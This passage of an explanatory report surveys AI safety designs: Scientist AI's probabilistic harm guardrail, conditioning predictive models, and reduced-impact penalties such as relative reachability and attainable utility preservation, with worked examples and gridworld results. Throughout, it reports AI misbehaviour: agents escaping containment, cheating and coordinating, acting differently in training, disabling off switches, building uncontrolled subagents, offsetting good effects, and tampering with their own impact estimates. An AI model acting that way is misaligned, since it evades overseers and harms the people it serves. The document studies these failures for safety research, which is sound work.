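| All pumps accept the patch | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Older pumps need restarting | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Older pumps lose their dose settings | 5% | 40% | 2% |

The last column adds up to 2.32 per cent, so a guardrail that uses the average will allow the patch. But if the older pumps do lose their settings, the hospital has accepted a 40 per cent risk.

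In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues look for a safer way to estimate harm. They assume that one of the theories is right, but not which one. Following the majority of theories can miss a danger that only the correct one predicts. Using the highest estimate from any theory ensures that the harm isn't underestimated, but one very implausible theory could then block every action.

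Their compromise consults only theories that are plausible enough. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least plausible, and keeps a theory if it has at least a share α of the combined plausibility of itself and everything above it. The bound is

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept

This holds at every step of the agent's work with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory.

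Suppose the predictor initially treated the three theories about the pumps as equally plausible, and the hospital wants 95 per cent confidence in the bound. Then δ is 0.05, and α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. With α at 0.01, the lost-settings theory is kept because its 5 per cent is more than 1 per cent of the total. The highest estimate is then 40 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the patch. With α at 0.1, that theory is dropped and the highest remaining estimate is 1 per cent. The patch goes ahead, but the guarantee holds with less than 70 per cent confidence.

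Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that is easier to calculate. It equals the largest figure in the last column divided by the product of δ and the true theory's starting plausibility. For the pumps, this gives 0.02 ÷ (0.05 × 1/3), or 120 per cent, which is no use to the hospital because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent.

The stronger bound also becomes less useful as the number of theories grows. If the predictor began with a million equally plausible theories, α would have to be below one in 20 million, so extremely unlikely theories could block the agent. The guarantee would not apply if the true theory was not among those the predictor began with.

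### A game with exploding prizes

In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues test these rules in a simple computer game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options and learns which ones give high rewards, but a reward above a certain limit causes an explosion and ends the game, so the most rewarding options are also the most dangerous. Each game lasts up to 25 moves, and the results are averages over 10,000 games.

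With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α close to 1, the agent exploded often. At intermediate values, the cautious rule performed much like the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment gives little reason to think that the stronger guarantee makes an agent both safer and more useful.

Even a guardrail with access to the true theory often failed to prevent an explosion when the threshold was 10 per cent. The threshold limits the risk of each action, so the total risk can still be high over a long task. If each of the 25 actions carries a 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 per cent.

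*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any program that labels every possible agent "safe" or "unsafe" will be wrong about at least one of them. The proof constructs an agent that runs the program on itself and then does the opposite of what the label predicts. This result is a further limit on guardrails that return only those two labels, but it does not rule out useful probability estimates for particular actions. A more practical worry is that an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem.

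### Setting the threshold and defining harm

With a guardrail, people decide in advance what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, instead of judging each action. The hospital must decide, for instance, whether a postponed operation counts. In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult question about values and do not resolve it. They think the definition of harm can be imperfect, because it affects only the guardrail and gives the predictor nothing to pursue. People could write it in ordinary language, and the predictor could consider several readings of an unclear phrase. But the guardrail will not block a kind of harm that the hospital's definition doesn't cover under any reading.

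The threshold is also hard to choose because it can block a tiny increase in the probability of harm and allow a much larger one. The safety case measures how much an answer raises the log-odds of harm compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose the threshold is 0.5. An answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to two in a million adds 0.69, so the guardrail withholds it. An answer that raises it from 20 to 29 per cent adds only 0.49, so the guardrail lets it through. A hospital that wanted to prevent the larger increase would need a lower threshold or an additional rule.

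The comparison with giving no answer assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. Doing nothing would not be cautious if the pumps were already giving wrong doses and the patch would correct them. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

Another problem arises if the predictor learns about harm from records, such as the hospital's incident reports. The theories "the pump injured a patient" and "the reporting system recorded an injury" will fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the reporting system. If α is small enough, the guardrail is very likely to keep both theories, so it can block the first attempt at tampering. Bengio and colleagues point out that this works only if tampering also counts as harmful under the theory about real injuries.

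People probably could not check many of the guardrail's estimates themselves. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors.

### What LawZero has tested

LawZero has published much more about Scientist AI's design than about its performance. In November 2026, the research listed on LawZero's website included a non-technical overview, the 2025 proposal and a set of experiments on existing language models, but no test of a complete Scientist AI.

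The researchers altered a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence of a text, then asked it which sentence that was. They tested models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All of them could easily detect and locate the changes, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to tell two kinds of alteration apart. Developers use one kind mainly in training and sometimes use the other when a model is in service, so the researchers discuss whether a model might be able to tell that it is in training. Such a model might behave well only during training, which would make tests done at that stage less informative. The experiments do not show whether Scientist AI would avoid this problem.

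The project is still at an early stage. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero would use to train and evaluate core components. LawZero had about 25 researchers in the middle of the year and hoped to have about 70 by the end of the year.

### Asking for text that an AI would write

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider how people might safely use a very capable language model if it were a pure predictor. They compare the process that collects its training text to a camera. A predictor can forecast what the camera will show, but the picture may not match the facts. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the camera, the predictor can correctly forecast that the camera will still show a diamond.

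Giving such a model a prompt amounts to asking what text would follow if the prompt appeared in the world. Hubinger and colleagues call this conditioning. They gave a version of the language model GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", meaning the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The model wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from a named research group, it wrote an article claiming to contain a full solution. The new prompt made that kind of article more likely, but its content could still be wrong.

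The main danger they describe arises when another AI is the most likely author. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess probably came from human players. By 2022, it almost certainly came from a computer. The same can happen with scientific papers. Suppose 1 per cent of papers come from AI systems, and that a paper as good as the one requested turns up once in every million human papers and once in every thousand AI papers. The chance that an AI wrote such a paper is then

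(0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 91 per cent

The predictor will therefore usually write what it expects an AI to write. If the most likely author is an AI that deceives its readers, an accurate prediction will be a deceptive paper. Hubinger and colleagues add that this can be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superhuman, just as it would be unwise to trust a person doing their best to imitate a malicious superintelligence.

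A predictor's forecasts of what future AI systems write will probably be safe if those systems are safe, but dangerous if they are dangerous, so the method fails in the situation where people most need it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking instead for what humans would write in a world without advanced AI. Developers could label the training text with its date and web address, so that a request can specify a trustworthy source. Asking for human writing limits what the predictor can offer, because the better the requested work, the less plausible it is that people produced it without AI. The researchers hope for human-level and slightly superhuman results.

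Scientist AI avoids part of the problem because people can ask whether a statement is true instead of asking for a document. But someone or something still has to suggest the statement. In LawZero's overview, a "generator" proposes ideas and a neutral "estimator" judges them. If the generator produces a clever but false argument, safety depends on the estimator giving it a low probability.

### A predictor in a loop

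The "master" program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky could work in three steps.

1. The program describes the situation and asks what a very capable agent with a certain goal would do next.
2. It carries out the answer.
3. It adds the result to the description and returns to step 1.

The whole system is an agent because it chooses actions to reach a goal and carries them out. This is true even though this loop doesn't change the predictor and every answer may be an honest forecast.

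Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". They argue that the agency would then be in separate code, which people can read and audit, and that the guardrail would check each action. In a system trained by rewards, the goals may be hidden inside the network.

This is a good reply when the code queries the predictor for the probability of each result and chooses by a written rule. It is less convincing for the loop above, where the code specifies the goal and the imagined agent chooses the methods. If a capable agent would mislead its overseers to reach the goal, then an accurate answer in step 1 will be to mislead them. Hubinger and colleagues allow for the same exception. They expect that a pure predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, unless it was predicting an agent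 that would.

The guardrail might catch such an action, but it could miss a series of steps that each carry an acceptable risk. The safety case suggests giving the entire task a risk budget and dividing it among the steps, but its formal argument does not cover agents built on the predictor. Showing that a predictor has no goals would therefore not show that a system using it is safe, and companies may have commercial reasons to build such systems.

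### How far today's language models fit

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and at this stage it most resembles a pure predictor. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), they then reward the model for answers that users approve of. This breaks the rule against rewarding consequences, because the user's reaction is a consequence of the answer. Such rewards can favour flattery over accuracy. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues thought that many models with further training of this kind were plausibly still predictors, but they were unsure, especially about those trained on human feedback.

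Training a model to predict text may itself teach it to imitate human aims. *AI Safety* suggests that this could explain "peer preservation", in which models break safety rules to protect other AI systems even though this does not seem to serve the user's goal.

When developers give a language model tools, its output can also start a search or run a program without a person reading it first. The system then works much like the loop above. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. These incidents show that the usual ways of building agents can produce unwanted goals, but not whether text prediction, later training with rewards or the use of tools was responsible.

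Scientist AI would be trained from scratch to avoid inheriting the habits of an existing language model. But Bengio and colleagues suggest an experiment that could start with a model trained only to predict text. Researchers would continue its training with contextualised data and the Scientist AI objective, then check whether it became safer and reasoned more accurately.

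## Reduced-impact AI: measuring and penalising change

Scientist AI's guardrail requires people to define harm first. Reduced-impact designs try to avoid this requirement by giving the system a general incentive to leave the world as it is.

Armstrong and Levinstein write the system's objective as

U = u − μR

Here *u* scores the task, such as curing a patient, *R* measures how much the system changes the world, and μ sets how heavily that change is penalised. The task score needs an upper limit that the system can easily approach. Suppose μ is 1, the limit is 1, and an ordinary treatment earns 0.95. Taking over the hospital's laboratories to perfect the treatment could add at most 0.05 to the task score, so it lowers the total if it raises *R* by more than 0.05. If *u* instead counted cured patients without limit, enough cures would outweigh any penalty. The next section covers how to choose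 μ and let useful effects through, but *R* is the harder part of the formula.

### Why every act changes everything

If *R* counted every physical difference, it would be enormous for any action. A program that shows one word on a screen sends out light that disturbs molecules in the air, which disturb others, and the differences grow with time. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that even lifting a finger can affect the weather and delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born.

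Armstrong and Levinstein count a difference as impact only if someone could have predicted it. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by that vote. If Alice's chance of winning was 50 per cent with either breakfast, the AI had no impact on the election by this definition.

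The baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. To give that world a definite probability, the designers can send the starting signal down a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let *X* be the event that the signal arrives and *¬X* the event that the gas blocks it. The AI then estimates how the future looks given *X* and given *¬X*, and *R* measures the gap. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest boxing the AI to hide the fact that it is running, so that people's reactions to this fact don't add to the gap.

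### Measuring the gap

One of their measures describes the world with a very long list of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The list leaves out the positions of atoms, and anything tied directly to the AI, such as its own electricity use. With millions or billions of varied entries, an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only needs to estimate them. If *V* is one complete set of values for the list, the penalty could be

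R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where the maximum is over all possible sets of values.

This formula is less sensitive than it looks. Suppose a list has only 30 yes-or-no variables and that, without the AI, each is independently as likely to be "yes" as "no". There are about a billion possible sets of values, each with a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI forces one variable to "yes", no set's probability changes by more than one in a billion, so *R* stays close to zero. It approaches 1 only when the AI controls nearly the whole list, so the penalty comes too late. Adding up the changes across all sets and halving the total would instead give 0.5 for the one forced variable. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as an example and say that "softer" versions could also work.

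Another measure asks how much it matters to know that the AI came on. It uses a large collection of utility functions, which might include the number of people alive in 50 years or the profits of a shipping company:

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

Here *u′* is any function in the collection, *S* is any set of other facts about the world, and *E* is the expected value. The AI's impact is low if learning that it was turned on barely changes the expected value of any function in the collection. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that a superintelligent system could choose functions that cover whatever people might care about, and add others as a precaution. The designers would then have to trust that system's choice.

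Their third measure treats an impact as small if nobody could later detect it. If no trace remains of a person who may have lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably changed very little. For an AI, the measure uses a hypothetical ideal reasoner who receives random pieces of evidence about the world 50 years from now. It is the share of all the evidence that the reasoner needs before favouring either "the AI came on" or "it didn't" by more than ten to one. An AI that reorganised the planet would leave traces in almost any sample, but the reasoner might need nearly all the evidence to detect a careful AI. A larger share means a smaller impact, so the penalty has to fall as the share rises. This measure fits badly with a human in the loop because it rewards the AI for leaving no traces, and overseers need traces to find out what it did.

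Armstrong and Levinstein proposed these measures without testing them. Later researchers moved to small simulated worlds, where a computer can calculate a penalty exactly.

### Compared with what?

In these simulations an agent moves through a grid of squares, learns by reinforcement learning, and can choose to do nothing on any turn. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into a baseline, which is the world used for comparison, and a measure of how far the present state deviates from it. At each step the agent receives

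task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

which has the same form as Armstrong and Levinstein's objective, with β in place of μ.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works if only the agent changes the environment, but otherwise the penalty also counts changes that the agent did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a conveyor-belt restaurant in which a dish of sushi travels towards a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored. The agent can therefore lower its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt first, which they call interference.

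Comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted removes this fault, since the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But it introduces another fault, called offsetting, in which the agent undoes what it achieved to reduce its penalty. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. Because the vase breaks in the comparison world, the agent is penalised at every later step while the vase is intact. It can therefore collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A medical AI with this baseline might cure a patient who would otherwise have died, and then let the patient die to lower its penalty.

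Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, a baseline called stepwise inaction. The agent is penalised once, when it rescues the vase, and gains nothing by breaking it afterwards. But comparing only the next moment misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, the fall has become part of the baseline. The usual fix is to simulate what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing, and compare this with what would happen if it had not taken the action.

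The repair is incomplete, as *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows with an example. An agent must open the front door to go to a shop, and if it then leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once it is outside, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce its penalty. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, the vase is intact there, and the agent has a reason to close the door.

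Stepwise inaction also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues observed in 2018 that a car judged against this baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee over its seats, because the coffee would also spill in the crash. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a worse case, in which the system stops steering because it calculates that this is the least disruptive choice.

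| Baseline | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent prevents changes that other people or nature would have made | It takes the customer's sushi |
| A world where the agent never acted | The agent undoes its own good effects | It puts the rescued vase back on the belt |
| Doing nothing from this step on | Harm that would follow from inaction costs nothing | The car crashes, or the front door stays open |

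Naiff and Goel think some offsetting is desirable over short periods, as with the door, but dangerous over long ones, because people make plans that depend on what the system has already changed. As a compromise, they suggest that the agent choose a plan for a limited period and compare it with doing nothing for that whole period. The designer still has to decide how long the period should be and what "nothing" means. For a machine that controls a ventilator, "nothing" could mean keeping the present settings or switching off, which would kill the patient.

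### Relative reachability

Given a baseline, a natural measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to it. Let reach(*x*, *y*) be the ease of getting from state *x* to state *y*:

reach(x, y) = the largest achievable expected value of γᴺ

where *N* is the number of steps taken and γ is a number no greater than 1. If γ is exactly 1, reach is the best achievable chance of ever arriving at *y*. In a predictable world this is simply 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it cannot. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away scores 0.81, so delay also counts as a loss.

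A penalty of 1 − reach(present state, baseline) is flawed because any irreversible action sets it to its maximum of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Many useful tasks require an irreversible action, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, and after that the agent can do further damage without increasing its penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues instead look at everything the agent could have reached from the baseline and ask how much of it is now out of reach:

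d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(present, s), 0)

The sum runs over every state *s*, and |*S*| is the number of states. Gains in reachability count as zero, so they can't cancel out losses.

A robot that can push a box but can't pull it illustrates the calculation. The box can be in the centre of the room, by the door, or at either of two places against a wall, which makes four states if we ignore the robot's own position. In the baseline the box is in the centre, and the robot could move it to any of the other three places. If the robot pushes the box against the left part of the wall, the robot can still slide it along the wall but can never get behind it to push it back into the room. With γ equal to 1, the figures are as follows.

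| Position of the box | Reach from the baseline | Reach after the push | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the room | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| By the door | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wall, left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wall, right | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The losses add up to 2, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Pushing the box towards the door would have carried no penalty, because the robot could push it back. If β is 4, the robot loses 2 points for pushing the box against the wall, and it will take a longer route around the box unless the detour would lose it more than 2 points.

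All four positions count equally here. If people care only about whether the box blocks the fire exit by the door, the push did no harm, but the robot is still penalised for it.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. In attainable utility preservation, the designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are goals the agent is not pursuing, and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them. Let *Qᵢ(s, a)* be the total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then did its best. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty is

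Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent's reward becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

In this formula, *R* is the ordinary task reward and λ, like μ, sets the weight of the penalty. Scale(*s*) is the sum of the *Qᵢ(s, ∅)*, and dividing by it expresses the penalty relative to what the agent could achieve by waiting.

Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary goals and could achieve values of 10, 8 and 2 on them if it waited. A shortcut would break a machine and change these values to 4, 8 and 0. The penalty is 6 + 0 + 2 = 8, which is divided by a scale of 20 and multiplied by λ, so the robot loses 0.4λ. With λ at 0.67, the value in Turner and colleagues' main experiments, it loses about 0.27.

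The reasoning is that designers often find and correct mistakes in a goal, but correction is useless if the robot has already broken an expensive machine needed for the right goal. Nobody knows the right goal in advance, but Turner and colleagues argue that when damage makes one goal harder to achieve, it tends to make many others harder too, so protecting an arbitrary selection of goals will often protect the right one.

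The formula deliberately uses the absolute difference, so it penalises the agent as much for becoming better able to pursue the auxiliary goals as for becoming less able. For example, a robot that is about to be shut down can achieve almost nothing once it is off. If it disables the off switch, its ability to pursue nearly every goal rises, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that gain. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want.

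The off switch also shows why delayed effects need care. Suppose the robot has two steps in which to disable the switch, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot stays on. With future rewards discounted by 0.996 a step, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the robot could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1 instead of about 250. If the robot simulates several steps of doing nothing after each choice, it ends up running in one case and switched off in the other, so the penalty is large.

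### Experiments in small worlds

In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used the sushi and vase worlds and a third world in which a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can take a short route that leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, or a slightly longer one that pushes it aside. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. The researchers then scored its final behaviour from 0 (the undesired outcome) to 1 (the best outcome) and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

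In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 with the starting-state baseline because they took the sushi, but scored nearly 1 with the other baselines. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while one with discounted relative reachability and the never-acted baseline scored 0 because it put the vase back. A badly chosen penalty was therefore worse than none in both worlds. In the box world, the agent with no penalty scored 0, as did every agent whose penalty measured only the difficulty of returning to the baseline. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1.

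The researchers chose β separately for each penalty and world, picking the value with the best average score. This score was hidden from the agent and already reflected what the researchers wanted. The results therefore show what the penalties can do under the best setting. People deploying such a system in a hospital would have no such score to help them find that setting.

In their 2019 tests, Turner and colleagues added the off switch and a person who paces back and forth in the agent's way. They used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The table shows which versions achieved the best outcome in each of five worlds.

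| Version | Box | Pacing person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
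| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, no simulation of later steps | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, with simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the full version passed every test, though Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass them all too if it also used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. The versions that simulated later steps had a perfect model of their world, which no real system has. More surprisingly, five random goals were enough in the box world. This supports the idea that an action that damages one goal usually damages many.

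In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues gave relative reachability a firmer basis. They reasoned that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They reward the agent for being able to complete a randomly chosen future task, but give no extra reward for completing it faster than it could have from the baseline in which it never acted. In a predictable world, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They also proved that it gives the agent no reason to interfere in such a world, though the proof does not cover worlds with chance events.

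The researchers tested the method on puzzles in which an agent collects coins and can trap boxes against the walls along the way. In a puzzle with three boxes, an agent with no penalty trapped all three. The exact version of the method ran out of memory on this puzzle, so the researchers used a neural network to estimate how easily the agent could complete future tasks. With the penalty based on this estimate, the agent trapped about one box per episode on average. The exact calculation had prevented all side effects in the smaller puzzles, so the remaining damage probably came from errors in the estimate.

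### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley designed SafeLife to make such tests harder. It is based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, and small disturbances can spread far. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells, then leaves through an exit. It earns nothing for the green patterns nearby. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent, and the agent never trains on this score.

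Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On 100 levels where the agent had to build patterns and nothing else moved, a moderate penalty reduced side effects from 0.35 to 0.21 of the maximum, while task performance fell from 0.48 to 0.42. A stronger penalty reduced side effects to 0.13 and performance to 0.26. In levels where some cells kept generating new yellow ones and the task was to remove red cells, even a light penalty raised the damage to the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new growth to bring the board back towards its starting state. This is the same kind of interference as in the sushi restaurant example. In levels where the agent only had to reach the exit, a very light penalty cut its success rate from 64 to 6.7 per cent without making it any safer.

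*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to the same game, SafeLife, which has billions of states, far too many for a table of values. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. Raising that number became the only auxiliary goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning how to raise it and the remaining 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same method without a penalty.

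| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns while yellow cells spread at random | 39% | 111% |

The result on the last task is the most impressive, because the simple starting-state penalty usually left the agent with no reward there. But the agents played on the same levels they had trained on, usually a set of eight. When the researchers used more levels in the easiest task, side effects tended to rise, although they stayed below those of the unpenalised agent. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one made the results worse, which had not happened in the small gridworlds, and the researchers could not say why. The penalty also does nothing to prevent accidents while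 the agent is still learning, and a strong enough penalty made the agent stop moving.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) left the task agent's reward unchanged and used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent, intended to work across different tasks. This depends on a side-effect signal built into the game, and a hospital has no such signal.

### From grids to language models

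Relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is already impractical for a large grid. An agent built on a language model may send emails, edit files and book appointments in an office, where the possible states can't even be listed. Naiff and Goel suggest teaching such a system what people regard as a large impact by having them rate its actions. They see an early form of this in ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained to decline certain requests. Declining is a form of inaction, and it is less safe when a nurse needs to know the maximum dose of a drug than when someone asks for a tasteless poem. Inaction is therefore still a problem as a baseline.

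According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most work on risky actions by language-model agents has been evaluation. ToolEmu, for example, replaces an agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so that dangerous actions have no consequences, while R-Judge checks whether a model can recognise a risky series of actions. An overseer can use these tests to decide which agents to distrust, but a penalty would have to be part of the agent's training or its choice of actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* trains agents on examples of what not to do. On new tasks that left unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained versions learned to ask. This matters because a human in the loop can't correct a misunderstanding they don't know about.

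### Building a second machine

Attainable utility preservation and relative reachability both measure what the agent itself can do. Naiff and Goel report an argument by Armstrong that this leaves a way around any limit on the agent's power. The agent can build a subagent that pursues the same task but that it doesn't control. The first agent's own abilities may hardly change, so its penalty would be small, however powerful the subagent becomes. The agent might get the same result by persuading a person to do the work.

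The argument holds only under two conditions. The second machine must be outside the agent's control when it starts to act, because otherwise its powers count as the agent's own, and building it must incur only a small penalty. Naiff and Goel say that these conditions are easy to meet, so they do not prevent the agent from gaining power this way.

Relative reachability avoids this problem because it penalises only losses of ability, and building a helper doesn't reduce those losses. But it doesn't limit the agent's power. An agent that controls enough resources can rebuild almost anything it destroys, so it can still reach nearly every state, and the penalty stays low even when the agent does great damage.

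A better reply is to return to Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse variables, which describe the world without reference to the agent. A change in air pressure in Dhaka counts the same whichever machine caused it. However, someone has to choose the variables, and the AI has to predict billions of them. Armstrong and Levinstein also acknowledge that many low-impact AIs can have a large effect together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but call this a patch and warn that repeated patching ends "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe".

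### The system that estimates its own impact

In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, the AI calculates the penalty *R* from its own predictions. If its model of the world predicts that waste from a drug factory will kill the fish in a river, the AI can lower the penalty by avoiding the waste or by switching to a model that leaves out the fish. Naiff and Goel consider the incentive to switch models stronger than the better-known incentive to tamper with a reward signal. A false reward signal only raises the AI's score, whereas a false model of its impact also frees it to pursue its task in the real world.

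Armstrong and Levinstein offer a partial answer. Before changing its model, a low-impact AI would use its present model to predict the consequences. It would foresee a successor with a large impact and therefore leave the model alone. They do not find this fully reassuring, because it depends on exactly how the programmers defined the estimate. If the definition amounts to "the output of that box over there", the AI can satisfy it by altering the box.

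Another possible answer is to have something other than the agent estimate its impact. Naiff and Goel mention a separate classifier that learns from human ratings and does not change when the agent's model does, though they warn that the agent may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. A predictor such as Scientist AI might fill the same role, since its training would not reward it for reporting low impact. In either case, the overseers would have to prevent the agent from interfering with the estimator, and would depend on the estimator to predict effects they can't predict themselves.

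Even in an honest system, a concept of impact that people have checked against one model of the world may fit poorly once the system learns a better model. In their 2023 review, Naiff and Goel found little research on this problem or on tampering, and considered both as important as the choice of baseline.

### Small by whose standard?

Naiff and Goel repeat an example of Armstrong's that casts doubt on whether designers can limit harm without first working out what people value. In it, an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be a trivial change by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. The measure has to treat people as more important than rock, and physics provides no reason to do so.

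Turner and colleagues' experiments with random goals are the best reply so far. Their agents preserved green cells, people and vases without any information about which of these mattered. But the penalty still reflects the agent's own options. For a robot that moves supplies around a hospital, a blocked corridor may put far more states out of reach than a patient's death. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states in their relative reachability measure, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, which would make the penalty depend on human values again.

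Naiff and Goel accept that impact depends on values, but argue that it is easier to learn than everything people want. The system needs to judge only small changes precisely; for large ones, it just needs to recognise that they are large. It can also use rough substitutes for what people value. People may not care about the Moon for its own sake, for example, but anything that made it disappear would affect many things they do care about. And people who disagree about whether a change is good often agree that it is big. Naiff and Goel give the example that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was momentous.

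For the remaining disagreements, they propose treating an action as high-impact if anyone considers it so. In a hospital, this would protect a patient whose objection everyone else thought minor. But if one member of the ethics committee regarded any gene therapy as a momentous change, it would also stop the system from offering gene therapy to patients who want it.

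## Getting useful work from a reduced-impact system

The simplest way for a system to avoid changing the world is to do nothing. Armstrong's post *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013) describes an AI that makes a paperclip inside a sealed box. An hour later, an antimatter bomb destroys the box and everything in it, including the paperclip. Armstrong deferred the question of how anyone could get useful work out of such a system. The later proposals all rely on a person to do something that isn't part of the penalty formula, such as setting the strength of the penalty, reading a message or approving a plan.

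### Turning down the penalty

The most obvious method is to adjust μ, the weight of the penalty in the objective U = u − μR. The operator starts with μ so high that the system does nothing, then lowers it until the system does something useful.

Suppose a hospital asks a reduced-impact AI to treat a patient with a rare disease, and the system has three options. Doing nothing has a task score *u* of 0 and an impact *R* of 0. The intended treatment has a task score of 0.9, because it may fail, and an impact of 3. Taking over the hospital's laboratories and suppliers to perfect the treatment has a task score of 1 and an impact of 50.

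The treatment beats doing nothing if 0.9 − 3μ is above zero, so μ must be below 0.3. It beats the takeover if 0.9 − 3μ is above 1 − 50μ, so μ must be above 0.1/47, or about 0.002. The top of this range is about 140 times the bottom, so a suitable value is easy to find. An operator who starts at 1 and keeps halving μ will get the treatment at 0.25 and can stop there.

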